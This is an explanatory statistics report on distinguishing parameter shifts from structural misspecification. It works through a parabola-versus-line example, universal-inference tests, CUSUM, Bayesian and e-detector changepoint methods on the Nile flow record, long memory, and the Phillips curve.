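# Parameter shift and structural shift in learned models: when to retune a model and when to change its class

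## Two ways a fitted model can fail

A statistical or machine-learning model is usually a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Fitting the model means choosing parameter values that make the formula match past observations as closely as possible. For example, a shopkeeper in a cool climate who heats with electricity might predict each day's consumption from the outside temperature using a straight line, which is an intercept plus a slope times the temperature. The intercept and slope are the parameters. The model class, or family, is the set of all such lines, which are the models the shopkeeper can reach by changing parameter values alone.

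A line that matched last year's bills can start to predict badly for two different reasons. Suppose the shopkeeper insulates the walls. Heating now takes less electricity for each degree of cold, so the old slope is too steep, but a flatter line fits the new days as well as the old line fitted the old ones. This is a parameter shift, a change in the world after which some other member of the current class fits well. The remedy is retuning, which updates the parameter values within the same class. Now suppose the shopkeeper installs air conditioning. Consumption is now high on both cold and hot days and lower in between, a shape no straight line has. This is a structural shift, a change after which no member of the current class fits well. Retuning will still find the best available line, but that line will fit poorly. The shopkeeper needs class revision, which means moving to a different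 or larger class, perhaps lines with one bend.

Parameter shift and structural shift both first appear as a run of bad predictions, so a learner (the person or program that does the fitting) can easily mistake one for the other. A learner who only retunes after a structural shift will have to retune again whenever conditions change. If only the parameters have shifted, moving to a richer class makes the model more complex than it needs to be. The decision to change class therefore depends as much on the added complexity as on the evidence.

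Econometricians use "structural break" for what this report calls a parameter shift, an unexpected change in a regression's coefficients while the form of the equation stays the same. A standard tool for finding one, the Chow test, compares the coefficients of the same equation before and after a known date. Statisticians use the term this way too. *Tests for constancy of model parameters Over time* (2026) reports a structural break "in underlying parameters" in a Dutch case, where poor forecasts of the capacity needed for so-called TBS treatments had led to an inquiry by the national Ombudsman.

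### The best member of a wrong class

A class is misspecified when it does not contain the process that generates the data. Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, a review of the problem in physics, write this as $P^{*} \notin \{P_\theta : \theta \in \Theta\}$, where $P^{*}$ is the true process, $\theta$ a setting of the parameters, $\Theta$ the set of all possible settings and $P_\theta$ the model at one of them. A class can be misspecified from the first day, before anything in the world changes, and the misfit can stay too small to notice for years. $P^{*}$ includes hidden variables and causes, so a model that reproduces every observable pattern through the wrong mechanism is still misspecified, although no observation of those patterns could reveal it.

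Fitting goes ahead whether or not the truth lies in the class. What it finds, given enough data, is the member closest to the truth, and "closest" has an exact meaning. Call the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what then happened its log score; higher is better. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth to a model is the log score that a forecaster loses, on average per observation, by predicting with the model instead of with the true probabilities. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. The best-fitting parameter, which statisticians also call pseudo-true, minimises it:

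$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log p^{*}(Y \mid X) - \log p_\theta(Y \mid X)\big]$$

Here $X$ is the input, $Y$ is the outcome, and the average is over both. The first term does not contain $\theta$, so the same parameter also maximises the average log score, which is how Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016) define it in *Models as Approximations — Part II*. For a straight-line model with Gaussian noise of fixed variance, this parameter gives the least-squares line.

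The statisticians Peter Huber and Halbert White worked out how estimates behave when the model is wrong. As *Interpretation of Linear Regression Coefficients under Mean Model Miss-Specification* (2014) summarises their results, the estimates still converge, with approximately normal errors, on well-defined population values. With more data, the error bars tighten around $\theta^{*}$ even if the model class is badly wrong, so a stable, precise estimate is not evidence that the class contains the truth.

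### Four sources of one bad prediction

One day the shop's consumption is far above the line. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, distinguish four possible causes of such a failure. It may be noise, for example because somebody propped the door open, and the next day at that temperature will look ordinary. It may be a local exception, such as the annual stocktaking, when the lights stay on all night, which recurs on its date and affects no other day. It may be a parameter shift, so that other cold days will be off too and a new slope will correct them all. Or there may be structure outside the class, as with the air conditioning, where the errors form a pattern that no slope removes.

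These cases look the same when the miss first occurs. Telling them apart requires checking whether the model misses again on the same input, whether it also misses on similar inputs, and whether another model in the same class would have predicted all the results. The size of the miss is a poor guide. Li and colleagues point out that one extreme observation can be very surprising and carry almost no evidence of missing structure, while small deviations that recur across related inputs can add up to strong evidence. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues similarly note that black hole mergers are rare, but detectors register them at rates that agree with theory, so each new one counts as a success for the model.

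A learner can recognise noise and local exceptions fairly easily by observing the same input repeatedly. It is harder to distinguish a parameter shift from structure outside the model class, because a misspecified class can produce what looks like a parameter shift even when the law behind the data has not changed.

### A straight line through a parabola

Suppose the true relationship is $y = x^2$ and the model class is straight lines. The example omits noise because noise with mean zero would not change the best line. At first the inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The slope of the least-squares line is the covariance of $x$ and $y$ divided by the variance of $x$. Both are 1/12, so the slope is 1. The line must pass through the averages, $x = 1/2$ and $y = 1/3$, so its intercept is $1/3 - 1/2 = -1/6$.

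Then the inputs move, and fall evenly between 1 and 2. The same calculation now gives a slope of 3 and an intercept of −13/6. (On any window the slope is twice the midpoint.) Someone who watches only the estimates sees the slope treble, and sees a retuned line that fits the new data exactly as well as the old line fitted the old data. Here are the three lines the learner might hold, with the root-mean-square error of each in both windows:

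| Inputs used for the fit | Slope | Intercept | Error on 0 to 1 | Error on 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | −1/6 | 0.075 | 1.16 |
| 1 to 2 | 3 | −13/6 | 1.16 | 0.075 |
| 0 to 2 | 2 | −2/3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The fitted parameters changed even though the law did not. With enough observations, a Chow test on a noisy version of these data would indicate a structural break when the inputs crossed 1. *Dealing with Drift of Adaptation Spaces in Learning-based Self-Adaptive Systems* (Gheibi and Weyns, 2022) distinguishes covariate drift, in which the inputs change but their relation to the outcome does not, from target drift, in which that relation changes. The parabola example involves only covariate drift, but it looks like target drift because the fitted line is the wrong shape. If the model class had included parabolas, the parameters would have stayed the same.

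This holds for other curves too. *Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) shows that, among processes with the same average response to each input, the least-squares line depends on the distribution of the inputs if and only if that response is not linear. Its sequel accordingly defines a fitted quantity as well-specified if it does not depend on that distribution. Two studies that fit the same equation to the same variables can therefore report different slopes, without either having made a mistake, if they sampled different parts of a curve. Importance weighting corrects for a shift in the inputs by counting old observations more heavily where the new inputs are common, but if the old and new ranges do not overlap, there are no old observations to weight in the new range.

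The bottom row of the table shows where the misspecification starts to matter. On a window of width $w$ the best line misses the parabola by $w^2/\sqrt{180}$, so doubling the width quadruples the error, here from 0.075 to 0.30. Whether 0.075 matters depends on the noise. If each measurement varies by 0.3, a learner confined to one window could run for a long time without detecting the misfit, and arguably would not need to. Buja and colleagues make the general point that a model is more likely to look well-specified over a narrow range of inputs. When the inputs spread over the whole range, no line fits well, and the learner faces a structural shift even though the curve has not changed.

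Returning to the old inputs distinguishes the parabola from a real parameter shift. At $x = 0.5$, the old line predicts 0.33 and the new line predicts −0.67. If the law had changed from the old line to the new one, the new line would hold everywhere, and an observation at 0.5 would now be −0.67. Under the parabola, the observation is 0.25. The old line is still nearly right on the old inputs and the new line is nearly right on the new inputs, but each is badly wrong on the other range. Both relationships hold at the same time, so no single line can fit both ranges.

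Returning to the old inputs is not a perfect test. The law might have changed and then changed back, in which case the old line would fit again even though the law had changed in between. Alternating between old and new inputs addresses this, because a law that switches exactly when the inputs do is just a law with more structure than a line. A harder problem is that some old inputs, such as last winter's weather, may be impossible to reproduce. With many input variables, it is also no longer obvious what counts as going back. Buja and colleagues warn that differences in where the inputs fall are easy to spot with one variable but can become virtually undiagnosable with several if only separate summaries of each variable survive.

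Small samples can also mislead a learner. Lines fitted to two small sets of points from the same window of the same noiseless parabola will differ, because the points fall at different places on the curve. A learner that tracks the slope from batch to batch may attribute this variation to noise or to a change in the process that generates the data, when neither exists.

### Evidence against every member at once

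Ideally, a running measure of whether the model class is still adequate would not require returning to old inputs, and would not signal a problem whenever the current parameters are out of date. Bad predictions from the current line are not enough, because another line might have predicted well. The same evidence has to count against every line in the class.

One way to get such class-level evidence is a contest between the class and a rival predictor. Before each observation the rival states its probabilities, using earlier observations only. Afterwards, multiply together the probabilities that the rival gave to what happened, and divide by the corresponding product for the best single member of the class, chosen with full hindsight:

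$$E_t = \frac{\prod_{i \le t} q_i(y_i)}{\max_{\theta} \prod_{i \le t} p_\theta(y_i)}$$

Here $q_i(y_i)$ is the rival's probability (or probability density) for the $i$-th outcome, and $p_\theta(y_i)$ is that of the class member with parameters $\theta$. The comparison deliberately favors the class, because we fit its parameters to all the data but never revise the rival's forecasts. If the rival still comes out far ahead, no choice of parameters would have let the class match it. *Universal Inference* (Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan, 2019) introduced the method behind this ratio. The method needs no regularity conditions, but we must be able to compute the best fit within the class or an upper bound on its likelihood.

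The ratio rarely grows large if the class is right. Suppose that some member $\theta_0$ generated the data. The best member in hindsight scores at least as well as $\theta_0$, so $E_t$ is never larger than $M_t$, the ratio of the rival's product to that of $\theta_0$. We can think of $M_t$ as the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against $\theta_0$. Each step multiplies the wealth by $q_i(y_i)/p_{\theta_0}(y_i)$. This factor averages at most 1, because weighting it by $p_{\theta_0}$ cancels the denominator and leaves the rival's probabilities, which sum to at most 1. The gambler's wealth is therefore at most 1 on average whenever play stops, and it can never be negative. If the gambler stops on reaching 20, this can happen in at most one game in twenty, since otherwise the average would exceed 1.

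By Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, the probability that $E_t$ ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$ if the class is right. A learner who accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm therefore sets the threshold at 20, or at 100 for a 1 per cent risk.

An ordinary significance test's guarantee holds for one look at a sample of a size fixed in advance, but a learner that monitors its own predictions looks all the time. People also look repeatedly. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, cite an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56 per cent admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data. A test is called anytime-valid if its guarantee holds however often anyone looks and whenever they stop. Such a test loses some power in exchange. According to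 *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023), universal inference is typically less efficient than the usual likelihood-ratio test, by a factor of about 2 to 4, in the simple settings where the usual test applies.

When the class is wrong, how quickly the ratio grows depends on the range of the inputs. Suppose the data follow the parabola with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.3, and the rival is the parabola itself with the same noise. Each observation then raises the natural log of the ratio, on average, by the mean squared misfit of the best line divided by twice the noise variance. That is about 0.49 when the inputs are spread over 0 to 2, and about 0.03 when they are confined to one window. The threshold of 20 corresponds to a log ratio of 3, and the rival must make up a further one to two units, or a little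 more, because the best line is chosen in hindsight. The average log ratio therefore crosses the threshold after about 11 observations in the wide case and about 130 in the narrow one. These figures assume a rival that knew the curve beforehand. A realistic rival has to learn the curve as it goes, and it predicts less well while it learns. Li and colleagues use a catch-all predictor, which keeps a smoothed count of the outcomes seen at each input and assumes no model family.

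A low ratio does not show that the class is correct, because the rival may simply have been bad. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues hold that no diagnostic can confirm a correct specification. A high ratio can also mislead. If the denominator includes only single lines that hold for all time, a real parameter shift will drive the ratio up too, since no single line fits the data both before and after the shift. To tell a parameter shift from missing structure, the learner has to let the class include members that change their parameters at some date. Even this enlarged test can miss the parabola for a while if the inputs move once from the low window to the high one, because two lines and a change date fit the whole record to within 0.075. If old and new inputs are mixed together, no change date gives a good fit, and the ratio starts to grow at the faster rate. The test therefore needs the inputs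 to return to the low window.

### What a learner can do about it

A learner whose predictions have gone wrong can wait, retune, repair locally, revise the class, or stop learning from the data.

Waiting is right when the next observation could settle the question and the delay does little harm. By convention, particle physicists wait for a result of five standard deviations before they claim a discovery. Such a result has a chance of about 3 in 10 million under the old model. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues illustrate the reason for this convention with an excess of photon pairs at the Large Hadron Collider, which reached a local significance of 3.9 standard deviations in 2015 and then disappeared.

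Retuning is the natural first response to a persistent error because it takes little effort and is often enough. *Adaptive Nonlinear Control with Online Identification and Receding-Horizon Optimization* (2026), a control engineering paper, considers a machine whose controller re-estimates quantities such as mass and friction while the machine runs, and lists signs that re-estimation will not help. Errors stay large after a refit, or improvement on the fitting data does not carry over to validation data. Residuals depend on the input or the operating regime. Estimates keep reaching their permitted bounds, or they change substantially when the data window moves a little. The parabola shows this last sign, since moving the window by 0.1 changes the slope by 0.2. The paper treats these as signs of *possible* structural inadequacy, because a short stretch of data generally cannot prove it.

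Local repair records an exception or adds a correction for particular inputs without changing the model class. This is the right response to the stocktaking night. Its weakness is that it can fit any anomaly. Li and colleagues note that a list of exceptions grows with every new anomalous input, whereas a rule that explains them all stays the same length and also predicts future anomalies. A shopkeeper who writes in a correction for each hot day will have accurate records of past heatwaves but no forecast for the next one. In physics the danger is more serious, because such a correction can hide a discovery.

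Changing a model's class takes more work than retuning it, but sometimes nothing else works. In 1998 two teams of astronomers measuring how fast the expansion of the universe was slowing found that it was speeding up. No parameter value in a cosmology without a cosmological constant could fit that result. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues recount that the teams and their colleagues checked whether dust, calibration or selection bias could explain it before anyone accepted the larger class of models.

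When the measurements are faulty or the learner has no better class to switch to, it is sensible to stop learning from the data. The control-engineering paper recommends this for a moving machine. If a refit does not restore good predictions, the supervisor should enter a predefined safe mode rather than keep refitting, because building an unrestricted new model while the machine is running is far harder than estimating parameters. Faulty measurements were the problem in 2011, when the OPERA experiment recorded neutrinos that appeared to travel faster than light. A theory fitted to those arrival times would have modelled a fault in the timing equipment.

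## The Nile at Aswan: a changed average or a wrong model of the noise

Statisticians often test change-detection methods on a record of the Nile's annual flow at Aswan, in southern Egypt, from 1871 to 1970. A copy comes with the statistical software R, and its help page, R Documentation's *Flow of the River Nile*, quotes a 1978 description of the series, "with apparent changepoint near 1898". In the data the R Project publishes with its source code, the annual flow averages 1,098 up to 1898 and 850 from 1899 on, in units of 100 million cubic metres. The standard deviation is about 135 before the drop and 125 after it.

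The simplest model class for such a record is a constant average plus noise that is independent from year to year. Within this class, the drop is a parameter shift, and retuning the average corrects for it. But persistent noise, in which dry years tend to follow dry years for decades, can produce the same drop while the average stays constant. In that case, the class was misspecified from the start because it assumed independent noise.

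Knowing the cause of the drop would help in choosing between these readings. *Change point estimation based on Wilcoxon tests* (2016) calls the building of the Aswan Low Dam, between 1898 and 1902, the "popular explanation". The timing is suggestive, but the flow had already fallen to 774 in 1899, three years before the dam was finished. A reservoir that holds back part of a flood and releases it later should also change the seasonal pattern of flow much more than the yearly total. Some analysts date the drop to 1898 and others to 1899, probably depending on whether they name the last high year or the first low one.

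### Page's cumulative sum, year by year

E. S. Page proposed the cumulative-sum procedure, or CUSUM, in 1954. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, derive it from a comparison of two fully specified distributions, $f_0$ for the data before a change and $f_1$ for the data after it. Each new observation $x_t$ contributes a log-likelihood ratio, which is positive if $f_1$ gave the observation a higher probability than $f_0$ did:

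$$z_t = \log\frac{f_1(x_t)}{f_0(x_t)}, \qquad T_t = \max(0,\; T_{t-1} + z_t)$$

The procedure raises an alarm when $T_t$ passes a threshold $b$. For the Nile, let $f_0$ and $f_1$ be normal with means 1,100 and 850 and a shared standard deviation of 125. The log-likelihood ratio simplifies to $(975 - x_t)/62.5$, so flows below 975, the midpoint of the two means, increase the sum and flows above it decrease the sum.

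| Year | Flow | Log-likelihood ratio | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1888 | 799 | +2.82 | 2.82 |
| 1889 | 958 | +0.27 | 3.09 |
| 1890 | 1,140 | −2.64 | 0.45 |
| 1891 | 1,100 | −2.00 | 0 |
| 1898 | 1,100 | −2.00 | 0 |
| 1899 | 774 | +3.22 | 3.22 |
| 1900 | 840 | +2.16 | 5.38 |
| 1901 | 874 | +1.62 | 6.99 |
| 1902 | 694 | +4.50 | 11.49 |

The sum's highest value before the drop is 3.09, in 1889, and it stays at zero from 1891 to 1898. A threshold of 4.6 gives an alarm in 1900, the second low year, while a threshold of 6.9 gives one in 1901, when the sum barely exceeds it.

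The procedure works quickly because it resets the sum to zero whenever it would fall below zero. Without the reset, the high flows of the first 28 years would have taken the sum down to −55 by the end of 1898. Low years raise it by about 2 each on average, so it would have needed more than 25 years to get back to zero. Taking the maximum with zero is equivalent to choosing the starting date most favourable to a change each year.

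### False alarms against delay

A lower threshold gives earlier alarms and more false ones. At 3.0 the CUSUM would have signalled a drop in 1889, after two dryish years, and the flow was back at 1,140 the next year. The usual measure of this risk is the average run length, the expected time until an alarm if nothing ever changes. For independent data from $f_0$ it is at least $e^b$, so thresholds of 3.0, 4.6 and 6.9 guarantee averages of at least 20, 100 and 1,000 years. (The guarantee is loose. For normal noise, a standard approximation puts the true figure at 4.6 nearer 500 years.)

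Wang and Xie give the price in delay. If $\gamma$ is the required average run length, no procedure can achieve an expected delay much shorter than

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\log \gamma}{D(f_1 \,\|\, f_0)}$$

when $\gamma$ is large, and the CUSUM attains this. $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the new distribution to the old. For two normal distributions with the same spread it is the squared shift divided by twice the variance, which for the Nile is $250^2/(2 \times 125^2) = 2$. The formula gives 2.3 years for a run length of 100 and 3.5 years for 1,000, against 2 and 3 years in the actual record.

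The expected delay grows with the logarithm of the run length, so making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 14 months for a shift this large. The size of the shift matters far more. If the average had dropped by 50 instead of 250, the divergence would be 0.08, and the expected delay at a run length of 100 years would be about 58 years.

These figures overstate how well the procedure performs, because they use an average of 850 that nobody knew in 1899. An engineer could instead have based $f_1$ on the smallest drop worth detecting. With a target of 975, half the true drop, the alarm at a threshold of 4.6 comes in 1901, a year later than with 850. Another option is the generalised likelihood ratio procedure, which tries every new average and starting date and keeps the best combination, but its memory use and computing time grow with the record unless it discards old data.

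A single extreme year is harder to guard against. In 1913 the flow was 456, the lowest of the century, and that value has a log-likelihood ratio of 8.3. If it had come in the 1880s, the CUSUM would have passed both of the higher thresholds at once, even though no lasting change had occurred.

### A probability for every possible starting date

The CUSUM keeps only the most favourable starting date. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, keep them all and compute a probability for each. Their central quantity is the run length $r_t$, the number of observations since the last change (not to be confused with the average run length of an alarm rule). Each year the run either grows by one or ends, in which case $r_t$ falls to zero. The probability that it ends, called the hazard, is set in advance. The joint probability of the run length and the data then follows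 from the previous year's:

$$P(r_t, x_{1:t}) = \sum_{r_{t-1}} P(r_t \mid r_{t-1})\; P(x_t \mid r_{t-1}, \text{data in that run})\; P(r_{t-1}, x_{1:t-1})$$

The first factor contains the hazard, and the second is the probability that the model, fitted only to the current run, gave to the new observation. Dividing by the total over all run lengths turns the results into probabilities. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) notes that Fearnhead and Liu found the same recursion independently, and that dropping run lengths with very small probability keeps the list short.

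A simplified version for the Nile compares two possibilities, that a new run began with the 1899 flow or that the old run continued. Suppose the hazard is 1 in 100 per year and the forecaster, before seeing any data from a new run, expects its average to be near 1,000, give or take 200. The probability of a new run is then 8 per cent after the 1899 flow, 31 per cent after 1900, 57 per cent after 1901 and 98 per cent after 1902. The method is slower than the CUSUM because it has to learn the new average and starts with odds of 99 to 1 against a change.

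The forecast can adjust before an alarm because, as *Active multi-fidelity Bayesian online changepoint detection* (2021) explains, it averages the predictions for each run length, weighted by that run length's probability. At the end of 1901, the prediction for the next year is about 1,070 under the old run and about 850 under the new one, so the combined forecast is about 940. A year later, the combined forecast is about 820.

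Adams and MacKay define a change point as an abrupt variation in the parameters, with independent values before and after it. Every run therefore comes from the same model class. If that class is wrong, the recursion can still assign high probability to a change, because it can account for a stretch of badly predicted data only by starting a new run.

### E-detectors: alarms without known distributions

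Both methods need a probability formula for the flows. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, removed this requirement with a version of the gambling argument from the class-level test. Suppose that a new gambler arrives each year with one unit of money and bets from then on that a change has occurred. If nothing has changed by some stopping time $\tau$, no gambler can expect to have made a profit, so those who have arrived hold at most $\tau$ units between them on average. An e-detector is any non-negative running total $M$ with this property,

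$$\mathbb{E}[M_\tau] \le \mathbb{E}[\tau] \quad \text{for every stopping time } \tau,$$

whenever there is no change. The guarantee on false alarms follows in one line. If the alarm sounds when $M$ reaches $b$, then $M_\tau$ is at least $b$ at that moment, so the expected time to a false alarm is at least $b$. This holds exactly, for finite samples, and without assuming independence. Summing the gamblers' wealth gives a classical rule called Shiryaev–Roberts, and there is a CUSUM-style version too.

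The bets do not need a likelihood. For a quantity with known bounds, a gambler can multiply his wealth after each observation $x$ by $1 + \lambda(x - m)$, where $m$ is the highest average allowed before the change and $\lambda$ is positive but small enough that the wealth never turns negative. If the true average is at most $m$, this factor averages at most 1 whatever the shape of the distribution. Shin and colleagues applied their method to the points margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, assuming only that no margin exceeded 80. They defined the old regime as an average margin of −1 or worse and the new one as better than +1, and they required an average run length of 1,000 games. The alarm came during the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James had returned.

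Someone still had to specify which averages counted as "before" and which as "after". Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, drop that requirement. They run a separate set of gamblers against every distribution that might have held throughout, and raise the alarm only when even the least successful set has reached the threshold. For changes in an average that come late enough, the delay approaches the same limit as before (twice the variance times the logarithm of the threshold, divided by the squared shift). The change must come late because a process that changed on the first day is indistinguishable from one that was always in its new state. They also give a version that bounds the chance of ever raising a false alarm, but its delay is longer by an amount that grows with the logarithm of the date of the change.

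An alarm rule can have a long average run length and still often give early false alarms. A rule that is equally likely to sound after one year or after 199 years has an average run length of 100, but half of its users get a false alarm after one year. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, shows that e-detectors prevent this. With threshold $b$, the chance of a false alarm within $t$ years is at most $t/b$, and a similar bound holds if the user decides when to stop monitoring based on the data. He also proves the converse, that every alarm rule with this stronger guarantee comes from some e-detector. Rules that control only the average come from a weaker kind of process. For the Nile, a threshold of 1,000 means that the chance of a false alarm in the 28 years before the drop is at most 2.8 per cent.

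That bound applies to a specified set of no-change processes, which in Saha and Ramdas's main examples are independent draws from one distribution. Flows that depend on each other over decades fall outside that set even if their average never changes. An alarm may then correctly reject the hypothesis even though nothing changed.

### Long memory

The hydrologist Harold Hurst reported in 1951 that river records, including those of the Nile, stay above or below their averages for much longer than independent noise would. Benoit Mandelbrot and his collaborators later modelled this effect with stationary processes, whose statistical properties stay the same over time. In such a process, the correlation between flows $k$ years apart falls in proportion to $k^{2H-2}$, where the Hurst parameter $H$ lies between 1/2 and 1. The correlations fall so slowly that their sum is infinite, a property statisticians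 call long memory.

Long memory makes an average a much less reliable estimate of the long-run mean. The average of 70 independent years has about 12 per cent of the scatter of a single year, but under fractional Gaussian noise, the standard long-memory process, with $H = 0.85$, it has 53 per cent. A 70-year average well below the long-run mean is then unremarkable, even though it looks like a shift in level.

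A changing average can also be mistaken for long memory. *Robust Discrimination between Long-Range Dependence and a Change in Mean* (Gerstenberger, 2018) recounts a long dispute over whether long memory causes Hurst's effect. Bhattacharya and colleagues showed in 1983 that short-memory noise around a changing average produces it too. *On Discriminating Between Long-Range Dependence and Changes in Mean* (Berkes, Horváth and colleagues, 2006) adds that the standard plots of correlations and frequencies look very similar in the two cases. Most tests for long memory give false positives when the level shifts, and many tests for level shifts give them when there is long memory.

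### Splitting the record and testing the pieces

Berkes and colleagues designed a test that cuts the record at the apparent shift and looks for further shifts in each piece. There should be none if the record is a single shift with short-memory noise, but each piece should contain apparent shifts of its own if the process has long memory.

The test uses a retrospective form of the CUSUM. The statistic is the largest gap between a graph of the running total of the flows and a straight line joining the graph's two ends, divided by $s\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of observations and $s$ measures the noise. The estimated change point is where the gap is largest. The test then recomputes the statistic separately on the data before and after that point, and takes the larger value. If there was one shift and the noise has short memory, this value exceeds 1.48 in about 5 per cent of large samples.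 Under long memory, it grows without limit as the record lengthens.

For the Nile, the largest gap comes in 1898. The calculation below uses the ordinary standard deviation for $s$ and adds the correlation between each year's flow and the next.

| Years | Average flow | Correlation with next year | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1871–1970 | 919 | 0.50 | 2.97 |
| 1871–1898 | 1,098 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
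| 1899–1970 | 850 | 0.18 | 0.76 |

One cut removes most of the apparent dependence, and neither piece's statistic comes near 1.48. Berkes and colleagues use an $s$ that includes the correlations between observations up to $15\log_{10} n$ steps apart, which for the earlier piece would mean 21 lags from 28 years of data. The result fits a single shift in the average, but it is weak evidence because the test is poor at recognising long memory in records as short as the Nile's 100 observations. In Gerstenberger's simulations of strongly persistent series, with $H = 0.9$, the original version of the test detected the long memory in 0.3 per cent of samples of 500 observations and in 61 per cent of samples of 5,000. She obtained a better balance of errors with a different estimate of the noise.

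Berkes and colleagues met the same difficulty when they applied their test to the daily returns of the Dow Jones share index from 1992 to 1999. The returns became more variable partway through, so they tested for a shift in the level of the squared returns. The estimated change fell at observation 1,061 of 2,021, and the statistic was 1.34, just under the 10 per cent critical value of 1.36, so they could not reject a single change. To check how informative this result was, they simulated 1,000 series from a long-memory process tuned to look like the Dow Jones. The test rejected a single change in only a third of them at the 10 per cent level. Such series often consist of a calm stretch and a turbulent one, and cutting between the two makes the dependence within each look weaker than it is. The low correlations in the two pieces of the Nile record may be partly due to this as well.

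Betken (2014), in *Testing for change-points in long-range dependent time series*, gives a different test, which assumes a long-memory process with no change unless the data reject that hypothesis. It compares the ranks of observations before and after each date, so an extreme value like that of 1913 counts as just one more low year. *Subsampling for General Statistics under Long Range Dependence* (2015) applied this test to the Aswan flows and rejected "no change" at the 5 per cent level for every $H$ between 1/2 and 1. This is better evidence for a real shift than the split record gives, because the test allows for long memory, whereas the split record only failed to show it. However, the test applies large-sample theory to a record of only 100 years, and its result does not rule out some memory in the noise in addition to the shift.

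### What an alarm leaves undecided

The CUSUM of 1900 compared two members of one class. Its alarm means that a normal distribution around 850 had recently predicted the flows much better than one around 1,100, but both could still describe the river poorly. Showing that would require a class-level test, and over 100 years any advantage of a long-memory predictor over a class that allows one shift might well be too small for the test to detect.

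The choice between a shift and long memory matters more for long-term forecasts than for short-term ones. Berkes and colleagues suggest that for short-term forecasts it may be reasonable to fit a short-memory model to the data since the last estimated change, even if the process really has long memory. Next year's flow will probably be close to recent flows in either case. For forecasts over decades, a planner who believes in the shift can retune the model and expect flows around 850 indefinitely. A planner who believes in long memory needs a different class of model, and should expect flows to drift slowly back towards the long-run average and allow for another shift-like excursion in either direction.

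### How much of the old record to keep

Even a forecaster who is sure of the break must decide which years to average. Including years from before the break biases the average, because they come from a different regime, but it also reduces the variance. Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann studied this trade-off in 2007, and it is easy to work out for a simple average.

Suppose there are $m$ years since the break, that the forecaster adds the last $w$ years before it, and that the average moved by $\Delta$ while the noise kept its variance $\sigma^2$. The squared error expected in the estimated average is

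$$\left(\frac{w\,\Delta}{m+w}\right)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{m+w}$$

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Using only the new years gives $\sigma^2/m$. Comparing the two shows that the old years help exactly when

$$\frac{\Delta^2}{\sigma^2} < \frac{1}{m} + \frac{1}{w}$$

For the Nile the left side is 4, and the right side can never exceed 2. A forecaster who had known of the break in 1899 should therefore have excluded the old years from the average immediately, even with only one new flow measurement. If the flow had fallen by 50 instead of 250, the left side would be 0.16, and including all 28 old years would have improved the estimate for the first eight years after the break. The CUSUM would have needed about 58 years to detect such a fall, so a forecaster who waited for its alarm would have kept the old years in the average for about 50 years too long. The added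 error would have been modest, since the bias could never exceed 50 in a river that varies by 125 from year to year.

A forecaster can also do better than simply keeping or dropping the old years by giving their average its own weight. For the actual Nile break, the best weight is 20 per cent after one new year and 5 per cent after five. But that calculation assumes there was a break and requires its size, which the forecaster has to estimate from the same few new years. Under long memory, the flows before 1899 come from the same process as those after it, and a forecaster who discards them loses more than a quarter of the evidence about the river's long-run average.

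## The US Phillips curve: drifting coefficients and a missing variable

A central bank's forecast of inflation affects inflation, whereas a forecast of the Nile has no effect on how much water reaches Aswan. The bank sets interest rates in response to its forecast, and firms and workers set prices and wages according to what they expect the bank to do. This feedback makes it harder to tell whether a model needs new parameters or a new form.

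The Phillips curve relates inflation to unemployment. William Phillips found in 1958 that British wages had risen faster when unemployment was low. Cochrane (2018), in *Friedman 1968 at 50*, notes that economists often state the relation in terms of wages, or use the gap between actual and potential output in place of unemployment. The simplest version is a straight line, with inflation equal to an intercept plus a negative slope times unemployment.

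In the 1960s such a line described the United States well. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, unemployment averaged 6.7 per cent in 1961 and consumer prices rose by 1.0 per cent. By 1969 unemployment had fallen to 3.5 per cent and inflation had risen to 5.5 per cent. The least-squares line for 1960 to 1969 has a slope of −1.2, so each one-point fall in unemployment went with 1.2 points more inflation. The line for 1970 to 1979 has a slope of +0.3. In 1975, when unemployment reached 8.5 per cent, the 1960s line would have predicted a 2 per cent fall in prices, but prices rose by 9.1 per cent.

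### Expected inflation

Friedman (1968), in *The Role of Monetary Policy*, had argued before most of this happened that the trade-off was only temporary. Edmund Phelps reached a similar conclusion independently. Workers and employers care about what wages will buy, so they add the inflation they expect to whatever they bargain for. Low unemployment therefore raises inflation above the expected rate, not above some fixed rate:

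$$\pi = \pi^{e} - \kappa\,(u - u^{*})$$

Here $\pi$ is inflation, $\pi^e$ is expected inflation, $u$ is unemployment, and $\kappa$ measures how strongly inflation responds to unemployment. At the natural rate of unemployment, $u^*$, inflation equals expected inflation. If a government holds unemployment below $u^*$, inflation will keep exceeding expectations, and expectations will rise to catch up.

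An economist who leaves out $\pi^e$ and regresses inflation on unemployment alone gets the slope

$$-\kappa + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\pi^{e}, u)}{\mathrm{Var}(u)}$$

The second term depends on how expected inflation and unemployment moved together. In the 1960s expected inflation probably rose while unemployment fell, which made the curve look steeper than it was. In the 1970s expected inflation was often high when unemployment was high, which could make the estimated slope positive even with $\kappa$ unchanged.

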